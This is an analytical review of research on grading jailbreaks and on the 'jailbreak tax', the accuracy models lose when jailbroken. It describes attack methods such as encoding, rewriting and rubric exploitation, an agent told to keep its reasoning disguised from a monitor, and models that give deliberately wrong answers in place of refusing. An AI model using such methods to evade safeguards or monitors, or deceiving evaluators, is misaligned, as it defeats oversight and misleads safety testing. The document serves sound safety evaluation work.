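true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For a reported rate of 15%, this gives a true rate of roughly 5%. But 257 failures are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. That rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 16%, which would put the true rate between zero and about 10%. When successes are rare, it is safer for people to check every success the grader reports, along with a sample of the failures.

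### How a developer scores attacks on its own system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic decided which answers earned attackers money in its first public tests of the classifiers. A model without safeguards first answered each forbidden question several times. A language model then made a rubric from the information that most of these answers shared. The rubric gave a point for each item and none for repeating words from the question. Another model marked the attackers' answers against the rubric.

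An answer counted if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average score. If the unguarded model averaged 8 points out of 12, for instance, an attacker's answer needed 4. This threshold affected the results. Under it, nine of the 113 reports that attackers submitted answered more than six of the ten questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, none answered more than five.

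Attackers mostly exploited the rubric instead of defeating the safeguards. In some of the highest-scoring reports, they reworded questions into apparently innocent ones. In others, they drew very long answers that earned points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less helpful than their scores implied. The reworded prompts passed the classifiers partly because they had lost their harmful meaning, but the answers still earned credit under the rubric for overlapping technical content.

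The same paper's automated tests required less detail but added two checks. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answers, including at least two distinct harmful topics. It also couldn't be a refusal, and a final grader had to confirm that it answered the original harmful question.

Cunningham and colleagues kept the half-score rule for the 2026 tests and used it to decide which answers counted towards a high-risk vulnerability. In the later rounds, they paid a bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail, to encourage attackers to seek fuller answers.

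Scoring against an unguarded model measures how much of that model's help an attacker has recovered, but not how dangerous the help is. Half of an answer may be useless if the model is weak but enough to do harm if it is strong. The rubric can also give an attacker's answer a point for repeating a mistake, if most of the unguarded model's answers contain it.

### Judging whether the advice is right

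Most of these graders check whether an answer looks like good advice. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they detect wrong advice, using 154 answers in which models gave harmful-sounding but deliberately inaccurate advice instead of refusing. StrongREJECT rated 95.5% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, JADES 79.2% and a single-verdict judge 57.8%.

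Wu and colleagues' own grader, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks their order. It still passed 42.2% of answers, though some of these passes may be correct because nobody verified that every answer was wrong. With a different judge model and search tool, SEAV passed only 18.2%, which again shows how much the pass rate depends on the judge.

In this test, the single-verdict judge did better than JADES and StrongREJECT, the reverse of their order in Mu's comparison. A grader can agree closely with people about which answers look complete but still be poor at detecting false ones. Checking facts doesn't always fix this. Chu and colleagues' optional fact-checking step raised JADES's accuracy by more than ten points, to 97%, on questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, but it made no improvement on Wu and colleagues' deceptive answers.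 JADES passed 81.8% of those with the step switched on.

Graders also often accept instructions whose steps are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues rearranged 137 ordinary how-to guides so that at least one step came before something it depended on, such as baking dough before mixing it. Of the guides each grader had accepted in their original order, StrongREJECT rejected 1.5% after the change, JADES 15.8% and SEAV 61.0%.

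Human labellers can also struggle to judge whether a harmful answer is correct. Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, which gave their labellers a fair chance of spotting errors. For the most dangerous subjects, only a specialist may be able to tell a working procedure from one that only looks plausible, and specialists are too expensive to grade thousands of answers. If the labellers can't tell, a grader that matches their labels perfectly will repeat their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also found that their rubric did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from information that would help someone cause harm.

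The correctness of an answer matters less for some requests. Wu and colleagues give examples of requests that the model should refuse even if its answer would be inaccurate: sexual material involving children, routes to weapons of mass destruction, and threats against identifiable people. For these requests, checking whether the model refused is a reasonable test of whether it broke the rules, though it doesn't measure how much the answer helped the user.

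Researchers can avoid judging dangerous advice by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Correctness is then easy to check, but a model's accuracy on these tasks may not reliably predict the quality of its answers to harmful requests.

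## Why did many early jailbreaks produce poor answers?

In 2024 and early 2025, researchers found that many jailbreaks stopped models from refusing but produced vague, wrong or incoherent answers. Suppose again that a model refuses requests for bread recipes, and a jailbreak produces a sourdough recipe with no baking time. The jailbreak may have only partly overcome the model's tendency to refuse, so the model left the time out. Or it may have fully overcome that tendency but made the request so hard to process that the recipe came out incomplete. A model less prone to refusing would fix the first problem, while a more capable one might fix the second.

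A poor answer often doesn't show what caused it. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of failed answer: those that contradict the request, drift to another subject, get the facts wrong or make no sense. Contradicting the request suggests that the model was unwilling to help, and gibberish suggests that the jailbreak made it less able to. But a factual error, such as a wrong oven temperature, could have either cause, or the model may never have learned the right temperature.

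### Testing ability without refusals

Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models with refusal training (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B), using all 313 of their forbidden questions. On GPT-4o, only two of the jailbreaks had an average StrongREJECT score above 0.5 out of 1. Refusals and vague answers both lower that score, so the researchers ran two more tests in which the model had no reason to refuse.

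In one test, they applied the jailbreaks to the same forbidden questions but sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, an unaligned version of the open model Mixtral, so differences in its scores across jailbreaks should come from its ability to answer. In the other test, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and sent them to GPT-4o. The exam has an answer key, so this test didn't need a grader.

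Souly and colleagues then compared these results with how often each jailbreak had stopped the three trained models from refusing. In both tests, jailbreaks that stopped more refusals tended to produce worse answers.

This is good evidence that jailbreaks can reduce a model's ability, but weaker evidence that getting past refusals itself reduces it. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, the method that had done so badly in their own comparison of graders. If a jailbreak garbles a request until no model can understand it, the models will produce nonsense that contains no refusal phrases. Such a jailbreak would appear to produce a lot of compliance, and models would also score badly on both ability tests when it was used. A handful of these jailbreaks could produce the trend by themselves.

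The exam test had 171 questions, so an accuracy of around 80% has a margin of error of about six points, and small differences between jailbreaks could be due to chance. GPT-4o might also have refused some harmless questions because the text around them looked like an attack, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer.

### Harmless questions that a model refuses

Neither test used a model that would have refused the question without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to study real jailbreaks without grading dangerous advice. They also needed to know how well the same model would have answered if no jailbreak had been needed. So they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, and then jailbroke those models.

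The experiments used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biosecurity, and 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K. Harder problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions at five difficulty levels.

The simplest way to make a model refuse was to give it a standing instruction, which the jailbreaks weren't allowed to edit, not to answer questions on the topic. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems, but the 8B version refused only 69.5%. Training the models on questions paired with refusals was more dependable, with both versions refusing about 95%.

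The remaining method relied on a model's existing refusal training. GPT-4o reworded school mathematics problems to be about harmful subjects while keeping their numbers and logic, so a sum about apples might become one about bombs. The resulting dataset is called EvilMath, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of its problems.

A model might get an EvilMath problem wrong because rewording spoiled the problem, for example by dropping a number, or because the subject is strange. To control for this, Nikolić and colleagues made UnicornMath, which replaces EvilMath's harmful subjects with harmless ones that are equally unusual in mathematics problems, such as unicorns and magic potions. They say they kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model could solve the UnicornMath version. If the model solves that version but, once jailbroken, gets the harmful one wrong, the jailbreak is the likely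 cause.

The published accuracies don't quite fit that description. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 56.5% on UnicornMath, but it should have scored close to 100% if the set held only problems it could solve. The figure was presumably measured before the filtering. In that case, rewording the problems lowered accuracy a lot even without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original school problems but only 52.0% of UnicornMath. The problems chosen for rewording may already have been harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain a 43-point gap.

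UnicornMath is therefore a much fairer baseline for EvilMath than the original problems. It may be too low, because the UnicornMath problems went through two rounds of rewording and EvilMath went through one. If the second round spoiled some problems that were still sound in EvilMath, the comparison understates the damage done by the jailbreaks.

Nikolić and colleagues also checked whether making a model refuse one subject reduced its general performance. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on subjects it was still allowed to answer changed by −1.5 to +2.8 points.

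### Calculating the jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak on the questions it didn't refuse. The tax is the percentage of BaseUtil lost under the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under the most damaging jailbreak, the tax was 91%, so the model solved about 8.5% of the problems it answered (0.09 × 93.9%).

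The tax leaves out refusals, so working out how many right answers a jailbreak produces also requires its success rate. Suppose a jailbreak with no tax gets the model to answer 20% of the school problems. It produces right answers to 0.20 × 93.9%, or 19%, of them. A jailbreak with a 60% tax that gets the model to answer 95% produces right answers to 0.95 × 0.40 × 93.9%, or 36%. The second jailbreak produces nearly twice as many right answers, although most of its answers are wrong.

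Leaving out refusals also means that the baseline accuracy and the jailbroken model's accuracy can cover different questions. If the jailbroken model answered only the hard questions, it would score below the baseline even if it had lost no ability. This could matter in the biology test, where one of the jailbreaks drew answers to fewer than 20% of the questions. Calculating the baseline on only the questions that the jailbroken model answered would remove the problem.

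A reply counted as an answer only if it came in a prescribed format, such as a number at the end of the reasoning. (Nikolić and colleagues write that it also had to be correct, but then JailUtil would always be 100%, so they can't have applied the rule that way.) A reply that turns into gibberish therefore lowers the success rate, as a refusal would, and doesn't count toward the tax.

Multiple-choice questions also understate the damage, because a model that guesses at random is still right about a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline of 79.2% on the biology questions, so pure guessing would give a tax of (79.2 − 25) / 79.2, or 68%. In mathematics, where a guess is almost always wrong, the tax can come close to 100%.

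### From no loss to almost total loss

The eight jailbreaks used six types of method: cancelling the instruction to refuse, retraining the model, putting example conversations before the question, adding automatically generated text, translating the question, and having another language model rewrite the prompt.

The loss of accuracy, or "jailbreak tax", varied widely between jailbreaks. Cancelling the instruction to refuse didn't reduce accuracy in biology or mathematics, and retraining and example conversations reduced it only a little. These jailbreaks worked on models that had learned or been told to refuse, so the refusal methods themselves can't have destroyed much ability. But Nikolić and colleagues report that other jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. On school problems, jailbreaks that rewrote the prompt caused the largest losses.

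The losses were smaller in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model in the study tested with its original refusal training. Some jailbreaks got it to answer over 99% of the EvilMath questions. The highest jailbreak tax was 26%, which lowers accuracy from the UnicornMath baseline of 56.5% to about 42%.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between a jailbreak's tax and its success rate, which seems to contradict the trend Souly and colleagues found. Nikolić and colleagues' eight jailbreaks may be too few to show a trend that appeared across Souly and colleagues' 37, but the two teams also counted success differently. Souly and colleagues' phrase search counted a garbled reply as compliance, while Nikolić and colleagues' format rule counted it as a failure. If garbled replies produced much of the earlier trend, the trend should weaken under the stricter rule, as it did.

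The two studies also differed on rewriting by another model, which produced some of the best answers to Souly and colleagues' forbidden questions and some of the worst to Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics problems. This may be partly because the StrongREJECT score can miss errors that an answer key would catch. The kind of question probably matters as well. "How do I bake a sourdough loaf?" can be reworded heavily and keep its meaning, whereas changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the answer. The loss of accuracy measured on mathematics may therefore overstate how much rewriting harms answers to an ordinary request for instructions.

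Nikolić and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a jailbreak barely reduced a model's performance on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful agent tasks. That research tested only one jailbreak, and jailbreaks vary so widely in this effect that one result is weak evidence about the others.

### Lost intent and lost ability

A jailbroken model can give a wrong answer because of lost intent, meaning that the jailbreak changed what the question asks. Take the problem "Mina has 36 rolls and puts four in each bag. How many bags does she need?" A careless rewrite might describe Mina's bakery at length and ask how she should pack her rolls, but never mention that there are 36. The model could then give sensible advice on packing, which would be wrong according to the answer key.

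A heavy disguise, such as a code that replaces every letter with a symbol, can preserve a problem exactly but still reduce the model's ability to solve it. The model may make arithmetic mistakes because it has to decode the text and do the sum at the same time.

The jailbreak tax combines both losses into one number. Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit lost intent by telling the rewriting model to change only the text around the question. But models don't always follow instructions, so the question may still have changed.

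The results for problems of different difficulty offer a rough way to separate the causes. Suppose rewriting preserves the question in a share s of cases, and the model's answer is wrong in all the others. Then

JailUtil = s × BaseUtil, so JTax = 1 − s

The jailbreak tax is the share of baseline right answers lost, so lost intent should produce the same tax on easy and hard problems. Lost ability should usually produce a larger tax on hard problems, because they take more steps. If a jailbreak makes the model fail an extra 5% of the time at each step, the model loses about 10% of its right answers on two-step problems and about 40% on ten-step problems.

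Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy did not rise with difficulty. One rewriting jailbreak cut accuracy by 91% on school mathematics and by somewhat over 80% on the hardest competition problems. This fits lost intent better than damaged reasoning. The slightly larger loss on school mathematics also makes sense, because those are word problems with many details that a rewriting can drop, while competition problems tend to be more compact. The test isn't conclusive, since a jailbreak that completely wrecked the model's reasoning would also cause a large loss at every level.

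Results across model sizes also suggest that the poor answers came from information missing from the prompt. A more capable model should be better at working through a disguise, but it can't recover a number that the prompt no longer contains. For most of the jailbreaks, the tax was about as high in Llama 3.1 405B as in the 8B version. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the tax shrank in more capable models.

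On school mathematics questions, a jailbreak that rewrote the prompt got past the guardrails about as often as one that added generated text, but it reduced the accuracy of the answers far more. Adding text leaves the question's wording intact, so the rewriting probably did its extra damage by changing what the model was asked.

Lost intent doesn't explain every poor answer. In one problem, a worker is paid in kilograms of cargo, and the model had to work out how much more he earned than a colleague after several raises. It correctly answered 20 kilograms for the harmless version. Under a jailbreak that used example conversations, it gave a detailed explanation for the harmful version but answered 7 kilograms. It was solving the right problem but applied the raises wrongly partway through. Examples like this show that jailbroken models can lose ability even when the intent survives, but there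 are too few to show how often this happens.

Disguised requests can fail at two points. The model may be unable to decode the text, so it misses the intent that the text still contains. Or it may decode the text but then reason badly. In the product for end-to-end harm, the first failure lowers the share of prompts the model understands, and the second lowers the usefulness of its answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested three Claude models on disguised questions from a difficult science exam. Decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79, which suggests that many of the wrong answers came from failures to read the question. Part of the correlation may arise because more capable models tend to be better at both decoding and science.

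Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) found that models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled when they had to write their reasoning in it. Since the models could read the cipher, the drop in performance came from having to reason in such an awkward form. A tester who checked only whether the models could decode the prompt would have missed this problem.

The most direct test of rewritten prompts would be to have people answer each one without seeing the original. If their answers no longer match the original answer key, the rewriting has changed the question. If their answers match the key but the jailbroken model's don't, the model has lost ability or is withholding the correct answer.

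### Deliberately wrong answers

Some models stop refusing but give deliberately inaccurate advice, like the answers that Wu and colleagues used to test graders. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports no apparent cause for this tendency, which varied unpredictably even within a family of models. More capable models were better at this deception.

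The jailbreak tax is the same whether the model gets an answer wrong on purpose or by mistake. This problem is smallest where the refusals came from a standing instruction, because cancelling that instruction restored the model's full accuracy. It is larger for EvilMath, which depends on Claude's own refusal training. Some of the 26% loss could in principle come from deliberate errors, although the reasoning errors that Nikolić and colleagues show look like ordinary mistakes.

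This problem is less likely to affect Souly and colleagues' tests, because Dolphin's developers had removed its safety training and GPT-4o was unlikely to give a deliberately poor answer to a harmless exam question.

### Knowledge the model never had

Some jailbroken answers are poor because the model lacked information about the subject. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that, by GPT-4's judgment, jailbreaks could get models to answer nearly every request in a standard harmful set. Yet developers don't deliberately train models on reliable criminal know-how, and much of what the models may have picked up is fragmentary, outdated or false. Yan and colleagues suspected that jailbroken models were often making up answers and that the judges were accepting these answers as accurate.

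Researchers tested what the models knew by asking about 20,000 questions on drugs, weapons and financial fraud without using jailbreaks. On open questions, the answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models contained only 17% to 28% of the expected keywords. The models judged about 65% of true-or-false statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A refusal would also contain few keywords, so the low scores on open questions may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

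In the multiple-choice part, the models saw each question three times with the options in a different order. When they answered directly and without randomness, they were right all three times on 46% to 62% of questions. They were right at least once on 82% to 84%, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge. Guessing can account for nearly all of that gap. If a model knew 55% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would be right at least once on

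0.55 + 0.45 × (1 − 0.75³) = 0.81

or 81% of the questions. The models seem to have known roughly half the answers, with little hidden behind that.

The models were much better at planning. Yan and colleagues turned 50 harmful requests into 150 harmless tasks with a similar structure, and another model rated the resulting plans. On a scale from 0 to 1, all four models scored about 0.85 for completing the task and 0.7 for logic. Together, these results suggest that a model can lay out a convincing sequence of steps but fill it with unreliable details.

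Judges often missed such details. Yan and colleagues wrote 50 harmful questions and answers based on real information, then gradually replaced the facts with fabrications while keeping the malicious tone. They tested five judging methods with each of the four models. Even when no real facts remained, 13 of the 20 combinations counted at least 80% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. Some of these verdicts were right by the judge's own standard, since some judges rate how harmful an answer is, not whether it would work. But these verdicts would still inflate a success rate that readers take as a measure of danger.

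Yan and colleagues tested the models' knowledge without jailbreaks and edited by hand the answers they gave the judges. They didn't measure how many real jailbroken answers were fabricated, so their explanation of high success rates is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The jailbreak tax measures only the ability a model loses when jailbroken, so it leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly with or without a jailbreak, its tax is zero, although 40% of its answers are wrong. A user can therefore get bad advice even when the tax is low, and how bad depends on the model. Among the other models Yan and colleagues tried, Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, was right all three times on 21% to 36% of the questions, depending on the subject, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, was right all three times on 67% to 70%.

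## Do more capable models still give worse answers when jailbroken?

They do, but on exam questions the strongest models lose much less accuracy than weaker ones. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less. In May, Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, published a much larger test on mostly newer models.

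### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five models

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking working safeguards. Nineteen encode the text to disguise it, and the other nine use methods such as role-play or added text. Each is a fixed template, so applying it doesn't require a second language model.

The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and came from GPQA Diamond, WMDP Bio (the biology part of WMDP), VCT (virology), ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) and CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning problems). For each jailbreak and test, Zhu and colleagues asked the questions in ten ways, from a bare question to a request for long reasoning, and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would also try several ways.

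That choice also applies to the normal score, which is the best of ten ways of asking. If the normal score had come from only one, the choice would have hidden part of the loss.

Zhu and colleagues' measure, the relative loss, is the jailbreak tax calculated over every question, so a refusal or an unreadable reply counts as a wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out when they calculated the tax.

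The table shows averages across the five tests. The accuracies, and the losses in the middle rows, are calculated from the scores Zhu and colleagues published for each test.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when jailbroken | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
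| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Guessing makes the trend look flatter than it is. On WMDP Bio, where guessing is expected to score 25%, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%. That is a relative loss of 33%, but it is 47% of the accuracy the model had above guessing. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 3% of its accuracy above guessing.

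Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss at maximum thinking came from CloningScenarios, where its score dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. It lost an average of 2.9 points on the other four tests. The published scores are consistent with a CloningScenarios test of 33 questions (97.0% is 32 out of 33), in which case each question is worth about three points. All 28 jailbreaks are also compared with the same normal score, so if that score was high by chance, every jailbreak appears to lower performance more than it did.

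CloningScenarios also shows how the relative loss can mislead. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal score from 75.8% to 97.0% and its jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss grew from 17% to 25%, yet an attacker would have got better answers. For someone worried about harm, the jailbroken score matters more than the loss. At maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat a normal Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, and its average score came within about a point of a normal Opus 4.5's.

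### Reading the disguise

Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy mainly because they can read disguised text that weaker models cannot. Zhu and colleagues found four disguises in GPQA Diamond transcripts that Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 could not. This fits the strong correlation between decoding and accuracy in the same transcripts.

When the jailbreak didn't disguise the text, losses generally fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed in single digits. With the more complex disguises, losses fell gradually from one model to the next. Haiku 4.5 lost between 30% and 40% on every test, even the one that needs almost no reasoning, as one would expect from a model that often didn't reach the question.

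Tests of other developers' models suggest the same. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmless encoded text. The models could read only encodings that are common in training data, and struggled with the medium and hard ones. In *CipherBank* (2025), which also tests decoding of harmless text, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 32.3 on short passages, compared with 13.2 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Both did worse on longer passages.

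Models have improved a lot since then. In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier describes a test in which five newer models broke 65% to 86% of encryption schemes with known practical breaks. Breaking those schemes is harder than reading a disguised prompt that was written for the model to understand.

The accuracies may overstate how much of each disguised question the models understood. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model first worked on the disguised question and then received the answer options in plain text. A model that understood only a few words could still have picked the most likely option, whereas a request for harmful instructions comes with no options to choose from.

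### What still predicts a loss

Jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more on questions that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each test needs by comparing the models' normal scores when they answered at once with their best scores when they could reason first. Reasoning added 1 point on WMDP Bio, which is mostly recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 12.0% of its normal level on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

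In the earlier experiments on mathematics, the loss didn't grow with difficulty, which suggested that rewriting had changed the questions. Zhu and colleagues' templates leave the question recoverable, so a loss that grows with the need for reasoning looks more like lost ability. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that working through a complicated jailbreak competes with the reasoning the question needs, and that small errors then build up from step to step.

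The pattern is also less regular than the two extremes suggest. Scores on CloningScenarios fell by about 25%, more than on GPQA Diamond, although reasoning helps less on CloningScenarios. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the tests ranked in nearly the same order by loss as by reasoning demand, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only 0.60, because the loss on GPQA Diamond had shrunk to 5.5%. All of these correlations are weak evidence, because there are only five tests and they also differ in subject and length.

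The number of tokens a jailbreak adds to the prompt is a better-supported predictor because it is based on 28 jailbreaks. Its rank correlation with the loss was 0.69, and the correlation held both for jailbreaks that disguise the text (0.59) and for those that don't (0.72). The correlation was weakest on CloningScenarios, perhaps because encoding those long questions had already made the prompts very large.

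This doesn't show that length itself made the answers worse. Irrelevant padding can hurt accuracy on ordinary tasks, but the tokens in a jailbreak usually add work for the model, such as decoding a passage or following a set of rules. That is why Zhu and colleagues use the token count as a rough measure of complexity.

They also tested whether unusual text explained the loss. After controlling for the number of tokens, perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text) had a correlation of only 0.13 with the loss, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the burden of decoding comes from how long the text is rather than how unusual it is.

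That conclusion may go too far. A code that repeats a handful of symbols can produce predictable text even if it is rare in training data. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* describes a simple code that the models of 2025 failed to read, and attributes the failure to the code's rarity in training data and a nearly eightfold increase in tokens. If the encoded text was repetitive enough, perplexity would not reflect that rarity.

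Results on harmless programming tasks are similar. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), models generally understood programs less well as researchers made the code harder to read. But several small models did best on slightly altered code, possibly because they relied less on familiar names.

### Reasoning in disguise

If a guardrail checks answers as well as prompts, an attacker who disguises a question may have to disguise the model's reply too. Disguising the reply hurts the answer more than disguising the question alone, because models reason poorly in a cipher, as Guo, Sleight and Roger found in *All Code, No Thought*. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* reports that later models mostly did better with constrained reasoning than with none, though Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 differed widely in how well they handled the constraints.

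Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they tried nine of their jailbreaks on an AI agent. The agent had to complete open-ended biology tasks by searching the web, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It ran on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with any request, so refusals shouldn't have affected the results.

At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of its work in plain text, where a monitor could have read it. So the researchers told it to keep its reasoning, its messages to other agents and its final answer disguised. Its average score fell by 40%, from 58.6% without a jailbreak to about 35%. The score fell by under 2% with one jailbreak and by 76% with another. The same model's score had fallen far less on the exam questions.

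Zhu and colleagues call this test preliminary. It used 30 tasks for each jailbreak, and the agent often slipped back into plain text. Between 28% and 77% of its turns stayed in code, depending on the disguise, so the 40% figure comes from an agent that only partly kept to the code. An agent that stayed in code throughout might have done worse, while a more skilful attacker might have reduced the loss. The jailbreaks that didn't disguise the text also lowered performance by more than 10% each, so writing in code wasn't the only problem.

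The agent's tendency to switch to plain text also casts some doubt on the exam results. If a model decodes a question and then reasons about it in plain text, its score measures its ability, but not whether the exchange would get past a guardrail that checks all of it.

Agents that lose ability could also become more willing to help. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models inside several harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of plainly worded harmful requests. Inside three of the harnesses it complied with 20%, 24% and 72%, although other harnesses made little difference. Some agents comply without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak tax doesn't apply. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), four of five agents that operate a phone completed at least 78% of the harmful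 tasks and almost never refused.

### Why size didn't help in the earlier study

Nikolić and colleagues had found that the jailbreak tax was about the same in large and small Llama 3.1 models. Both this finding and Zhu and colleagues' result can be right, although they seem to contradict each other.

The two studies tested models in different ranges of ability. On the WMDP biology questions that both used, the three Llama models in the earlier study normally scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8%, and the Claude models in the later one scored between 82.2% and 89.9%. The strongest Llama model was therefore about level with the weakest Claude model, though the comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues picked the best of ten ways of asking. The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking may only start to shrink above that level.

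The jailbreaks differ even more. The largest losses in the earlier study came from attacks that rewrite the question, which can remove information that no model could recover. Zhu and colleagues' fixed templates don't include such attacks. Most of them encode the question, which a more capable model can decode. Greater capability should therefore help a great deal with their jailbreaks and much less with those in the earlier study.

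We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference contributed. That would take a crossed experiment, with the rewriting attacks run on the newer Claude models and the fixed templates on the Llama models. Rewriting may still ruin answers from the best models. Or newer models may do the rewriting more carefully, in which case the loss would shrink because the attacker's model had improved, not the target.

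The studies also differ in whether the models would normally have refused the questions. Nikolić and colleagues first made their models refuse them. Zhu and colleagues asked harmless questions that the models would normally have answered, and assumed that the losses carry over to harmful ones. Their method wouldn't detect a model that fully understood a disguised harmful request but still gave a vague or deliberately wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found that many apparently successful jailbreaks no longer count as successes once someone checks whether the advice is correct, so the losses on real harmful requests could be larger.

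Zhu and colleagues drew all their results from one developer's models. They expect the trend to hold elsewhere, and the decoding results from other families make that plausible, but nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on another family.

### Should a safety case count on lost ability?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A developer could argue in one that jailbreaks pose less risk than they seem to because a jailbroken model gives poor answers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to lower their risk estimate for this reason unless they have measured the loss in answer quality for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

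Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show where such a reduction would enter. In their example, a developer pays testers to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long it takes them. A formula then converts that time into risk:

P_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unguarded(r/Q)

Here P is the probability that an attempt to cause large-scale harm has succeeded after a given time, r is the number of requests the person makes, Q is the number they could make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time they spend on evasion. Suppose someone needs 40 requests and could make ten a week, but spends six weeks on evasion. Their chance of success after ten weeks is the same as it would be after four weeks with an unguarded model.

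The testers' answers get a grade from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. If a jailbreak makes the answers worse, this counts in the developer's favor, but only to the extent that the grader observed the decline. When Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, they assume that the assistant behaves like the unguarded model. In their illustration, the risk then takes three months to cross the limit, and the developer has promised to act within one month. If they had assumed that the jailbreak reduced the model's ability, that margin would have looked larger without any evidence.

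The best argument for Zhu and colleagues' advice is that attackers choose their jailbreaks. An average over 28 jailbreaks gives equal weight to many that Anthropic's classifiers nearly always block, but the loss of ability matters only for those that get through. The strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested evaded the deployed classifiers nearly every time and barely reduced ability. Even the best model's average loss of 7.7% would have overstated the loss from that attack.

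Small losses could still add up over a long project. In its 2025 report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a plan needed ten correct answers in a row, and a jailbreak made each one 7.7% less likely to be right, the chance of getting all ten would fall by 55%. The 40% loss in the agent test also suggests that jailbreaks reduce performance more on long tasks than on single questions.

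But the sum holds only if the attacker accepts every answer as it comes, and in practice people can ask again, compare answers or check them elsewhere. The loss in the agent test also depended on a monitor that forced the agent to disguise its work, so a developer who relied on that loss would also be relying on the monitor. And since the losses shrank with almost every stronger model, developers would have to remeasure any discount at each release. Opus 4.6 is already well behind Anthropic's current models. The advice seems right for any general discount, but a discount for one measured case is defensible only while the measurement is up to date.

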